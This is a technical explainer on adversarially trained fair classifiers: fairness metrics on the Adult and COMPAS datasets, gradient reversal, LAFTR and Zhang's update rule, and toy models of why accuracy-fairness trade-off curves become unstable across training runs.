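# Adversarially trained fair classifiers and the instability of their accuracy-fairness trade-off curves

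## Group fairness measures and the accuracy-fairness trade-off

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier to make decisions that depend as little as possible on a sensitive attribute, meaning a group membership such as sex or race that should not affect them. The method trains two neural networks together, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor performs the task, such as estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan. The adversary is trained to infer the applicant's sex or race from the predictor's output, and the predictor is also trained to make the adversary fail. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) introduced a widely used form of the method.

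The fairness weight sets how strongly training favors fairness over performance on the task. Raising it should make the classifier gradually fairer and somewhat less accurate. Often, though, rerunning the same code gives a different result, and the plotted points form a cloud instead of a curve. This is partly due to the two networks and partly due to the quantities on the plot's axes, which have peculiarities of their own even without an adversary.

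### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

The standard test case is Adult, a dataset of records on 48,842 people from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from features such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours, and sex is the usual sensitive attribute. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the dataset to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996 and, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), intended it as a benchmark for learning algorithms. Fairness researchers began using it in 2009. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

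*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses a version of the dataset in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. These shares are the groups' base rates, and the 19.7 percentage point difference between them will be important below. The $50,000 threshold is an odd choice. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall and the 89th among women. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression that classified 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women correctly, largely because "below the threshold" is nearly always the right answer for women in this dataset.

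The other widely used dataset is COMPAS, named after a risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica assembled it in 2016. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with race or sex as the sensitive attribute. The dataset is much smaller. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists 7,214 records, of which 6,172 remain after cleaning. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but mistakenly failed to apply it to those who did, which overstates the share of reoffenders.

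### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

A model may still be able to work out a person's sex from other features after the sex column is dropped. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings and reject dropping the column, or "fairness through unawareness", for this reason. In UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the relationship feature includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". Working hours are a weaker indicator of sex, with men outnumbering women by about seven to one among people who work more than 40 hours a week.

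Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, withheld sex from the classifiers they trained on Adult. Their plain logistic regression still gave men a positive prediction 19 percentage points more often than women, and a small neural network had about the same gap. Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting every feature correlated with sex might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data.

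Deleting the group column can even hinder debiasing. In a toy problem, Zhang and colleagues gave a model each person's group (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement that tends to be higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression put a weight of about 0.7 on each. After debiasing, the weights were 0.6 on the measurement and −0.6 on the group, so the model was using group membership to offset the higher measurements in group 1, which it could not do without the group column.

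### Three measures of a classifier's decisions

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, whether or not those predictions are right:

|P(predicted above | man) − P(predicted above | woman)|

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, takes the true outcome into account by requiring two rates to be equal across groups. These are the true positive rate (the share of people above the line whom the classifier puts above it) and the false positive rate (the share of people below the line whom it wrongly puts above it). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. All of these measures can be computed from a made-up classifier and 200 made-up people.

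| True income and prediction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000, predicted above | 21 | 6 |
| Above $50,000, predicted below | 9 | 4 |
| Below $50,000, predicted above | 7 | 3 |
| Below $50,000, predicted below | 63 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The classifier puts 28 men and 9 women above the threshold, so the demographic parity gap is 19 points. The true positive rate is 21 out of 30 (70%) for men and 6 out of 10 (60%) for women, so the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. The false positive rate is 7 out of 70 (10%) for men and 3 out of 90 (3.3%) for women. Papers differ on how to reduce equalized odds to one number. Le Quy and colleagues add the differences in the two rates, which gives 16.7 points here, while others report the larger difference, which gives 10. Equalized odds gaps from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

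Suppose the classifier made no mistakes. Its equalized odds gap would be zero, but its parity gap would rise to 20 points, because 30 of the men and 10 of the women actually earn above the line. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out the perfect predictor, which they think can hardly be called discriminatory. They add that parity allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Both points are sound as far as they go, but the first assumes that the true outcomes are not themselves the result of discrimination. A perfect predictor on Adult reproduces the 1994 pay gap exactly, so someone who attributes that gap to discrimination still has a reason to want parity.

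Improving one fairness measure does not necessarily improve another. When Rivas and Frank limited the parity gap of their neural network, the gap fell from 18.3 points to 10.0, but the true positive rate went from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women. These figures are averages of three runs with standard deviations of about 5 points, so the size of the change is approximate. Such a change is certainly possible, because Rivas and Frank also prove that a classifier with a parity gap of zero can have an equal opportunity gap of any size.

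### Scores, cut-offs and ABCC

A neural network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off, usually 0.5, turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. All three measures above are calculated only from these decisions, so they can change abruptly when the scores change slightly.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which changing the cut-off changes the parity gap, even though the scores stay the same. Two people in group A have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two in group B have scores of 0.45 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.5, one person in each group gets a yes, so the gap is zero. With a cut-off of 0.6, nobody in group A gets a yes but half of group B does, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

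The same thing happens when the cut-off stays at 0.5 and the scores shift slightly. Suppose 10 women out of 100 score 0.49, and a second training run gives them 0.51. The women's rate of positive predictions rises by 10 percentage points, even though the two networks are almost identical by ordinary standards. If the women's rate was well below the men's, the parity gap shrinks by 10 points.

Han, Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed to compare the whole distribution of scores. For each group, let F(t) be the share of its members who score t or less. Plotted against t, this is the group's cumulative curve, and the measure is the area between the two groups' curves, or ABCC:

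ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F_men(t) − F_women(t)| dt

It is zero only when the curves coincide, in which case every cut-off gives parity. For the four people above it is 0.1, the amount by which group B's scores exceed group A's. In the example of the 10 women it changes by at most 0.002. The absolute value is essential because, without it, stretches where one group's curve is higher would cancel stretches where the other's is, leaving only the difference between the groups' average scores, which can be zero for two quite different distributions.

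The parity gap is still reasonable to report, because a lender's customers are affected by its decisions and never see the cumulative curve. The gap also doesn't always vary much between training runs. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary classifier on Adult ten times, without any fairness method, and got an average parity gap of 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.69. ABCC, on the same scale of 0 to 100, was no steadier, averaging 18.4 with a standard deviation of 0.71. With thousands of people in the test set, those who cross the cut-off in one direction mostly offset those who cross in the other. The parity gap becomes unstable when training bunches many scores close to 0.5.

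Equal opportunity was far noisier in those ten runs, with a gap of 7.9 points and a standard deviation of 2.9. This is probably because it depends on the women who earn above $50,000, and a standard Adult test set of 15,060 people contains only about 550 of them. Even parity is noisy on the smaller COMPAS dataset, where the gap between the sexes averaged 13.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

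### Why parity can cost accuracy

A classifier is most accurate when it gives a positive prediction whenever that is more likely to be right than wrong. If this rule produces different rates of positive predictions for men and women, equalising the rates requires exceptions for some people, and each exception lowers the expected accuracy.

Zhao and Gordon formalized the conflict as a theorem, and for Adult the bound follows from counting. Suppose a classifier predicts "above" for the same share p of both groups. Since 31.0% of men are above the line, the classifier must be wrong for at least |31.0 − p| percent of men, and likewise for at least |p − 11.3| percent of women. For any p, these two error rates add up to at least 19.7 points, the difference between the base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. If a parity gap of d points remains, the two error rates add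 up to at least 19.7 − d points.

The floor is fairly low. Zhao and Gordon's network, trained for accuracy alone, had error rates that summed to 27.5 points, well above it. The theorem therefore rules out a classifier that satisfies parity and is nearly perfect for both groups. It does not show that a mediocre classifier must lose accuracy to satisfy parity, which has to be tested by experiment.

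How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with the original incomes, varied the income threshold, and applied three fairness methods at each threshold. Reaching parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The standard Adult task, which uses $50,000, is therefore a fairly easy test.

### The trade-off curve and the Pareto front

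Most methods that build fairness into training minimise a sum, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write in its general form as

task loss + λ × fairness loss

Here λ is the fairness weight. A penalty method computes the second term directly from the predictions, for instance as the difference between the groups' average scores, whereas adversarial debiasing computes it from the adversary's performance. At λ = 0 only the task loss remains, and training produces the unconstrained baseline. Training a model at each of several weights and plotting accuracy against unfairness gives the trade-off curve. Zhao and Gordon did this with adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset, producing a curve with five points.

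| Fairness weight | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unconstrained baseline) | 84.3% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 points |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The baseline dominates the model with weight 0.1, which is slightly less accurate and slightly less fair. The other four models form the Pareto front, where moving from any model to another improves one measure and worsens the other. A model on the front can still be a poor choice. Raising the weight from 0 to 5 reduces the parity gap by 15.7 points and accuracy by 0.9 points, while raising it further to 50 reduces the gap by only another 0.4 points and accuracy by another 3.5. A classifier that predicts "below" for everyone would also be on the front, with a parity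 gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of about 75%. The model with weight 50 loses about half of the baseline's accuracy advantage over this classifier.

These five points look like a proper trade-off curve, except for the second. It misses the front by 0.2 points of accuracy and 0.1 points of parity gap, which is less than the standard deviations in the ten baseline runs of Han, Chi and colleagues (0.34 for accuracy and 0.69 for parity gap). With only one value per weight, it is unclear whether a weight of 0.1 does harm or the miss is due to chance.

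### What a seed fixes

Luck affects the results through the random choices in a training run. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, in small batches. In adversarial debiasing, the adversary also starts from random weights. A random number generator produces all these choices, and the seed is the number used to start it. The same seed with the same code and data should reproduce the run. A different seed gives a different network even though the method is the same, and the spread of results across seeds is called seed variation.

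Published spreads often combine variation from training with variation from who ends up in the test set. In Rivas and Frank's experiments, a new seed also changed which people went into the training and test sets, and Han, Chi and colleagues also varied the split across their ten runs. Only the variation from training shows whether a training method is unstable.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

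Much of the machine learning literature uses "adversarial training" in a different sense, to mean making a classifier robust to small, malicious changes in its inputs. The adversary there is a search procedure rather than a network that predicts a person's sex. It slightly changes each input, such as a person's recorded age or weekly hours, in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the altered inputs.

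Robustness training is no substitute for debiasing. When Rivas and Frank applied it to Adult, their logistic regression became much more robust to altered inputs, but its parity gap on unaltered data fell only from 18.95 to 18.48 points. They had to add a separate limit on the gap to reduce it further. They also cite earlier work in which robustness training worsened an equalized odds measure on Adult.

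## How adversarial debiasing trains a classifier

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) brought adversarial training to fair classification. The idea came from domain adaptation, in which a network learns to describe data from two sources without revealing which source an example came from. Edwards and Storkey treated the two sexes as the two sources. Their network turned each record in the Adult dataset into a representation, a list of numbers computed in an inner layer, and an adversary predicted the person's sex from those numbers. They called the training procedure a heuristic and gave no guarantee that it converges.

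Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, used a simpler training method called gradient reversal and studied whose records the adversary should learn from. An adversary that learns from everyone pushes the predictor toward demographic parity, while one that learns only from people earning above $50,000 pushes it toward equal opportunity. In most cases, training the adversary on 500 people whose sex was known, or 1.5% of the training data, was enough to have a significant effect. Results varied much less across ten repeated runs when the adversary's data contained equal numbers of men and women than when it kept the dataset's mix of 67% men. Balancing the data also made the models fairer and less accurate.

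Two papers from 2018 gave the method its best-known forms. Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary from the representation to the predictor's output and changed the rule for updating the predictor. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues introduced LAFTR, which keeps the adversary on the representation but gives it a different loss.

Researchers still use adversarial debiasing. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies gradient reversal to hiring scores, and *When Popularity Fails* (Raj, Prateek and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to film and book recommendations. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) attaches an adversary to a network that chooses between treatments, which in the experiments include stroke drugs and marketing emails.

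### One training step

Suppose the adversary receives only the predictor's score s for each person. It estimates the probability that the person is a man as q = σ(us + b), where u and b are the adversary's weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

1. The program draws a small batch of people, for instance 64.
2. The predictor scores them, and the task loss L_P measures how badly the scores match their true incomes.
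3. The adversary computes q for each person. Its loss L_A is the average of −log q over the men and −log(1 − q) over the women in the batch.
4. The adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers L_A.
5. The predictor's weights move in a direction that lowers L_P and raises L_A.

The adversary needs the predictor's scores rather than its yes-or-no decisions. A small change in the predictor's weights usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the decisions would provide no gradient for training the predictor.

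If a person's score rises slightly, that person's contribution to L_A changes at the rate u(q − z), where z is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Suppose u is 2, so that a higher score makes the adversary more likely to predict a man, and q is 0.7. The rate is then 1.4 for a woman and −0.6 for a man. Raising L_A therefore means raising the woman's score and lowering the man's, while reducing the task loss moves both scores toward the true outcomes.

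The predictor gets no other information about fairness. If u is zero, the adversary has no effect on the predictor. If u has the wrong sign, perhaps because the adversary hasn't yet adjusted to changes in the predictor, the step widens the gap between the sexes. An adversary can also be too accurate. When q is close to z for everyone, the rate is close to zero and the adversary has little effect. Edwards and Storkey called the balance between predictor and adversary the key issue in training. They normally updated the two on alternate batches, but sometimes got better results by pausing whichever was too far ahead.

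Gradient reversal performs both updates in one pass. The program inserts a layer between the predictor and the adversary that copies its input unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary's weights sit beyond this layer and receive the ordinary gradient, while the predictor's weights receive the reversed one. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) writes out the objective that this implements. Without a further term specific to that paper, it is

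min over the predictor, max over the adversary: L_P − λL_A

Code often omits the minus sign because the program minimises the sum of the two losses and the gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient.

### The penalty from a perfect adversary

The objective has a simple meaning if the adversary is as good as it can possibly be. Let Ŷ be the predictor's output and Z the sensitive attribute. The adversary's log loss is lowest when q equals the true probability of each group given the output, and the loss is then the conditional entropy H(Z|Ŷ), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the output is known. The uncertainty beforehand is H(Z), which depends only on the sizes of the groups. The difference between them is the mutual information:

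I(Ŷ; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ)

Substituting the perfect adversary's loss into the objective gives

L_P − λL_A = L_P + λI(Ŷ; Z) − λH(Z)

The last term is a constant, so the predictor minimises its task loss plus λ times the mutual information between its output and the group. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove the underlying identity in *FR-Train*. Mutual information is zero only if the output and the group are independent, in which case every cut-off gives parity.

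An imperfect adversary's loss is higher than H(Z|Ŷ), which makes the penalty too small by λ times the difference. Two runs with the same λ therefore minimise slightly different objectives if one adversary is better than the other.

The penalty is also weak close to parity. Among the 200 made-up people in the first section, 28 of the 100 men and 9 of the 100 women had a positive prediction. An adversary with no information would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The best adversary with access to the predictions has a loss of 0.662, so a parity gap of 19 points lowers the loss by only 0.031 nats. This reduction is the mutual information between prediction and sex, and for small gaps it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so the penalty does little to improve a predictor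 that is already nearly fair.

The identity lets us compare the adversary's final loss with H(Z) to check how much it can recover about the group. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, reports a difference of less than 0.005 nats with λ at 1 and takes this as a sign that the adversary could recover little. In the made-up example, however, 0.005 nats corresponds to a parity gap of almost 8 points.

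The adversary's loss may also be near H(Z) because the adversary is too weak. The audit checked for this by lowering λ to 0.1. One model's adversary then predicted gender better than chance (a loss of 0.666, against 0.692 at chance). Another model's adversary still learned nothing, so the check is less informative for that model. A separate test is to train a new classifier on the finished representation. Such classifiers can often still recover the sensitive attribute, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems.

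The derivation also implies that raising λ never increases the mutual information. Suppose model A is best at a low weight and model B at a higher one. Each has the lower total at its own weight, and adding these two inequalities shows that B's mutual information cannot exceed A's. On Chen and colleagues' email data, however, the disparity between groups in the choice of email was smallest at an adversary weight of 0.05 and generally grew as they raised the weight toward 10. They suspect that a large weight makes training unstable. The comparison is slightly loose because they measured disparity in decisions, while the adversary worked on a hidden layer. Still, a penalty on the covariance between the network's output and the group, which needs no adversary, reduced the same disparity steadily as its weight rose.

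### An adversary on the output or on the representation

An adversary that sees only the classifier's output removes group information only from that output. Earlier layers may still fully encode a person's sex, which is harmless if nobody uses those layers for anything else. Madras and colleagues considered a case in which one organisation prepares the data and sells the representation to others, who train their own classifiers on it. The representation itself must then be free of group information, a stronger condition that Beutel and colleagues note can reduce accuracy if enforced exactly.

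LAFTR's classifier minimises L_C + γL_Adv, where L_C is the task loss and γ is the fairness weight. A further term, which is optional, rewards a representation from which the original record can be rebuilt. For demographic parity the adversary maximises

L_Adv = 1 − (mean error on group 0) − (mean error on group 1)

The error for each person is |h − a|, where a is the true group and h is the adversary's guess. The loss averages this error within each group first, so both groups have equal influence whatever their sizes, which is why it is called group-normalised. When guesses are 0 or 1, L_Adv is the share of group 0 that the adversary classifies correctly plus the same share for group 1, minus 1. It is 0 for an adversary that always guesses the same group and 1 for one that is always right.

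The bound on the parity gap follows from one particular adversary. Take any classifier built on the representation and guess "man" whenever it makes a positive prediction. For the 200 made-up people this recognises 28% of the men and 91% of the women, so L_Adv is 0.28 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.19, which is exactly the parity gap. The same works for every classifier, if necessary with the guesses swapped. The best adversary does at least as well as this one, so

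L_Adv(best adversary) ≥ parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation

If training drives the left side down to 0.05, no one using the representation can build a classifier with a parity gap above 5 points, even on purpose. This guarantee holds only if 0.05 is the value for the best possible adversary. A poorly trained adversary may have an L_Adv of 0.05 while the true maximum is much higher, in which case the parity gap could exceed 5 points.

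Madras and colleagues prefer LAFTR's loss to log loss because of unequal group sizes. In their example, 95% of people belong to group 0, and the representation is a single bit. When the bit is 0, 3% of people belong to the smaller group, and when it is 1, 40% do. Group 0 is more likely in both cases, so an adversary trained with log loss always predicts group 0 and has an L_Adv of zero. The best adversary under LAFTR's loss predicts the group from the bit and reaches an L_Adv of 0.37.

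This slightly overstates the problem, because log loss depends on the adversary's probabilities as well as its guesses, and the mutual information in the example is 0.032 nats, not zero. That is about the same as for the 19-point gap between two groups of equal size, so log loss still penalises unfairness to a small group too lightly. LAFTR's loss, however, can be hard to optimise with gradients, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge.

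The researchers also compared the two positions of the adversary on health insurance records, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. A new network predicted the age group from the finished representation with 78.7% accuracy, both after ordinary training without a fairness term and after training with an adversary that saw only the output and the true label. With LAFTR, the accuracy was 76.1%. Always guessing the larger group would be about 74% accurate, so LAFTR removed roughly half of the recoverable information about age group and the output adversary removed none. When the researchers trained classifiers for ten new medical tasks, LAFTR's representation gave the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of them.

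An adversary that sees only yes-or-no decisions has an even more basic weakness. Madras and colleagues point out that, under their loss, a perfect adversary of this kind just adds the parity gap to the task loss. A penalty method does the same without a second network.

### Zhang's update rule

Gradient reversal combines the task gradient and the reversed adversary gradient in a single update, which can end up helping the adversary. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, L_A, with respect to the same weights. Gradient reversal moves the weights along −(g − λh). If g is large and points roughly the same way as h, this step lowers L_A.

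Zhang and colleagues therefore move the weights along the negative of

g − proj_h g − αh

The first term, g, reduces the task loss. The second, proj_h g, is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it leaves the part of the task gradient that, to a first approximation, does not affect the adversary's loss. The third term raises the adversary's loss at a rate set by α, the fairness weight.

To see the difference, suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 4), h = (2, 0), a step size of 0.1, and λ = α = 1.

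| Rule | Change in the weights | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | (−0.1, −0.4) | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Zhang's rule | (0.2, −0.4) | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Gradient reversal makes faster progress on the task than Zhang's rule, but it lowers the adversary's loss unless λ is above 1.5. Zhang's rule raises that loss for any positive α.

However, lowering the task loss sometimes also makes the group harder to predict, and the projection deletes that part of the task gradient too. In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, Celis and Keswani (2019) ran their own adversary with and without the projection on Adult and on synthetic data, and always got fairer classifiers with it. But Roh and colleagues dropped the projection because it made their training less stable.

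### The guarantee and its premises

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor trained with their rule ends up satisfying demographic parity. They first show that an adversary at convergence does no better than one that ignores the predictor's output. The adversary could always switch to ignoring the output, so its loss can't be higher than that. Its loss can't be lower either, because the update rule would then push the predictor toward a constant output, which would raise the adversary's loss.

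The second part is the entropy argument above, that the output carries no information about the group if the best possible adversary has a loss of H(Z). For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the benchmark becomes H(Z|Y), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the label is known.

The proof needs all of the following:

- Some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same output. A neural network satisfies this, for instance with zeros in its last layer.
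- Some setting of the adversary's weights ignores the output and predicts the groups' overall shares. Nearly any adversary with a bias term satisfies this too.
- The adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's own weights, so that it has no poor local minima. This holds for a logistic regression on fixed inputs but not in general for a network with hidden layers.
- The adversary's loss is concave in the predictor's weights. This fails for neural networks.
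- The adversary is strong enough to find the best possible prediction of the group. Real adversaries have limited capacity and data, and only a few steps to respond to each change in the predictor.
- Both networks converge. Nothing in the proof ensures this.

The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is concave in the predictor's weights, but this fails even in the simplest case. If the predictor outputs a weighted sum of a person's features and the adversary is a logistic regression on that sum, then the log loss of a fixed adversary is convex in those weights. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that most uses of neural networks don't meet their assumptions, and that proofs about training generally need such assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it leaves users of the method without a guarantee.

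The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it perfectly. Celis and Keswani got such classifiers from Zhang's method on the three synthetic datasets where label and group were most strongly correlated.

### Zhang's result on Adult

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset with equalized odds as the goal. The predictor was a logistic regression. The adversary was nearly as simple, but it had an adjustable parameter that could turn the predictor's scores into almost yes-or-no decisions. This let the adversary respond to the decisions themselves, which equalized odds depends on.

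| | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| False negative rate, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The difference between the sexes in false positive rates fell from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the difference in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which seems a small loss. The classifier missed high-earning women almost as often as before, and the gap in false negative rates narrowed because it missed 222 more high-earning men. The published counts also imply that the parity gap fell from 17.2 points to 10.0, although that was not the aim.

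These results come from two training runs, one with debiasing and one without. Zhang and colleagues report that neither of the remaining differences is statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.62. Those tests check whether one trained model treats the two sexes differently, allowing for chance in who is in the test set, so they cannot show whether a second run would give a similar model. They are also not very sensitive, because the test set contains only 590 women who earn above $50,000. By the usual approximation, the true difference in false negative rates could be as large as 5 percentage points.

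With the original method, training ran into local minima and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until the researchers increased α over the course of training. In their list of open problems, they call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" because poor settings make it diverge quickly.

### What α controls

A trade-off curve requires a setting that shifts the trained model from accurate to fair. In gradient reversal, λ does this, at least in theory, because training settles where the two gradients balance (g = λh), and changing λ changes that balance. Zhang's α works differently. The argument below is derived from the update rule, and Zhang and colleagues do not make it themselves.

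A small step of size η under their rule changes the adversary's loss by approximately

ηα|h|²

The task gradient has dropped out because the projection removed the only part of it that could affect the adversary. As long as h is not zero, every step raises the adversary's loss, however small α is. Training therefore cannot converge to a compromise where the task gradient balances the adversary's remaining influence. If the guarantee's premises hold, a converged model is fair for any positive α, so a partly fair model has not finished training, and α mainly determines how fast it converges.

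A problem small enough to solve by hand confirms this. Let a be the gap between the groups, and let the task loss be ½(a − 1)², so that the most accurate model has a gap of 1. Let the adversary's loss be a constant minus ½a², which matches the quadratic shape of mutual information near parity. Adding a second weight that affects only accuracy would not change the result. With a starting value of a = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the gap changes as follows.

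| Fairness weight (λ or α) | Gradient reversal, 1,000 steps | Gradient reversal, 4,000 steps | Zhang's rule, 1,000 steps | Zhang's rule, 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With gradient reversal, the gap settles at 1/(1 + λ) and further training does not change it. With Zhang's rule, the gap shrinks toward zero at every weight. After 1,000 steps, the three models trained with Zhang's rule would form a smooth, convincing trade-off curve, but their training is unfinished. By 4,000 steps, the curve has mostly moved to the fair end.

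In the toy problem, the rule also lets the model approach parity but not stay there. When the gap is exactly zero, h is zero and there is nothing to project onto, so the full task gradient applies and pushes the model away again. With random batches, h is small and mostly noise near parity, so the projection removes a more or less random part of the task gradient.

Evidence from real training is mixed. Celis and Keswani, who use the projection, shrink α on a fixed schedule instead of using it to control fairness. They record the model as it changes and pick the most accurate version whose ratio of positive rates between the groups exceeds a chosen threshold. They explain that they cannot expect training to reach the optimum. Their trade-off is a choice of when to stop, which fits the derivation well.

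In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, however, changing the schedule for α altered which kind of fairness the models reached. That would not happen if α controlled only speed. The likely reason is the local minima, which the guarantee's premises exclude.

The direct test is to hold the fairness weight α fixed and train for two and four times as long. If the parity gap keeps shrinking, the original point on the curve depended on training time as much as on α, and two studies that use the same α but train for different numbers of steps should produce different curves.

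## Why the predictor and the adversary may not settle

Proofs that adversarial debiasing gives fair models usually describe the point where training should end. In FairITR, for example, Chen and colleagues prove that treatment decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute at the global optimum of the game between the two networks. This does not establish that training reaches that optimum. The best weights for each network depend on the current weights of the other, so they change as both networks train. Gradient reversal is the easiest version to analyse because each λ has a definite compromise that training ought to reach.

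### A toy model with two numbers

The model below is an illustration and far simpler than any real network. It reduces the predictor to w, the gap between men's and women's average scores, and the adversary to u, the slope with which it turns a score into a guess about sex. Let d be the gap of the most accurate predictor. At every step, with learning rate η, both numbers change at once:

w changes by −η[(w − d) + λu]

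u changes by +η[w − κu]

In the first line, the accuracy term moves the gap toward d, and the adversary term moves it away from d in proportion to the adversary's slope. In the second, the slope grows as long as there is a gap, and the constant κ damps that growth. For a logistic adversary with a small slope and groups of equal size, κ is roughly the variance of the scores, apart from constant factors in λ and the learning rate.

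Neither number changes when u = w/κ and w − d + λu = 0, which gives

w = dκ/(κ + λ)

This is a smooth trade-off curve. With κ = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the gap is 20 points at λ = 0, 10 points at λ = 0.1 and 1.8 points at λ = 1.

The path to the equilibrium is less smooth. The eigenvalues of the update are complex when λ is above (1 − κ)²/4, or about 0.2, and training then spirals around the equilibrium. On average, each step of the spiral multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the square root of

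1 − η(1 + κ) + η²(κ + λ)

With η = 0.1, this factor is below 1 when λ is below 10.9. Above that value, the spiral grows and training diverges. At λ = 10 the factor is 0.9955, so the amplitude of an oscillation takes about 150 steps to halve.

Suppose training at λ = 10 starts from the most accurate predictor and an adversary with a slope of zero.

| Step | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 points (men higher) |
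| 5 | 3.0 points (men higher) |
| 10 | 18.9 points (women higher) |
| 20 | 18.5 points (men higher) |
| Equilibrium | 0.2 points (men higher) |

The gap overshoots zero because the adversary lags behind the predictor. The adversary's slope is a running total of past gaps, in which each gap's weight decays over about 1/(ηκ) = 100 steps. The slope is therefore close to its peak when the gap reaches zero, and it keeps moving the predictor in the same direction until the predictor favors women by nearly as much as it used to favor men.

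### Why the scatter grows toward the fair end

Without noise, every run of the toy model at λ = 10 would settle within about a thousand steps from any starting point. Real training estimates its gradients from small batches, which adds new random noise at each step. The runs in the table below therefore include independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both brackets. At this noise level, the unconstrained baseline has a scatter of 0.7 points, about the same as in the ten baseline runs on Adult by Han, Chi and colleagues. The last column ignores the direction of the gap, as published measures do.

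| λ | Equilibrium gap | Standard deviation across runs | Average size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The scatter grows with λ for two reasons. A disturbance to the gap halves in about 7 steps at λ = 0 but takes about 150 at λ = 10, so many old disturbances are still present when training stops. The predictor's update also multiplies any error in the adversary's slope by λ. The equilibrium gap shrinks as λ increases, and from λ = 2 the scatter is larger than the gap.

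The average size of the gap falls until about λ = 2 and then rises, although the equilibrium gap keeps falling. The rise resembles the result of Chen and colleagues' email experiment, where disparity generally grew with the adversary's weight, though the cause may not have been the same.

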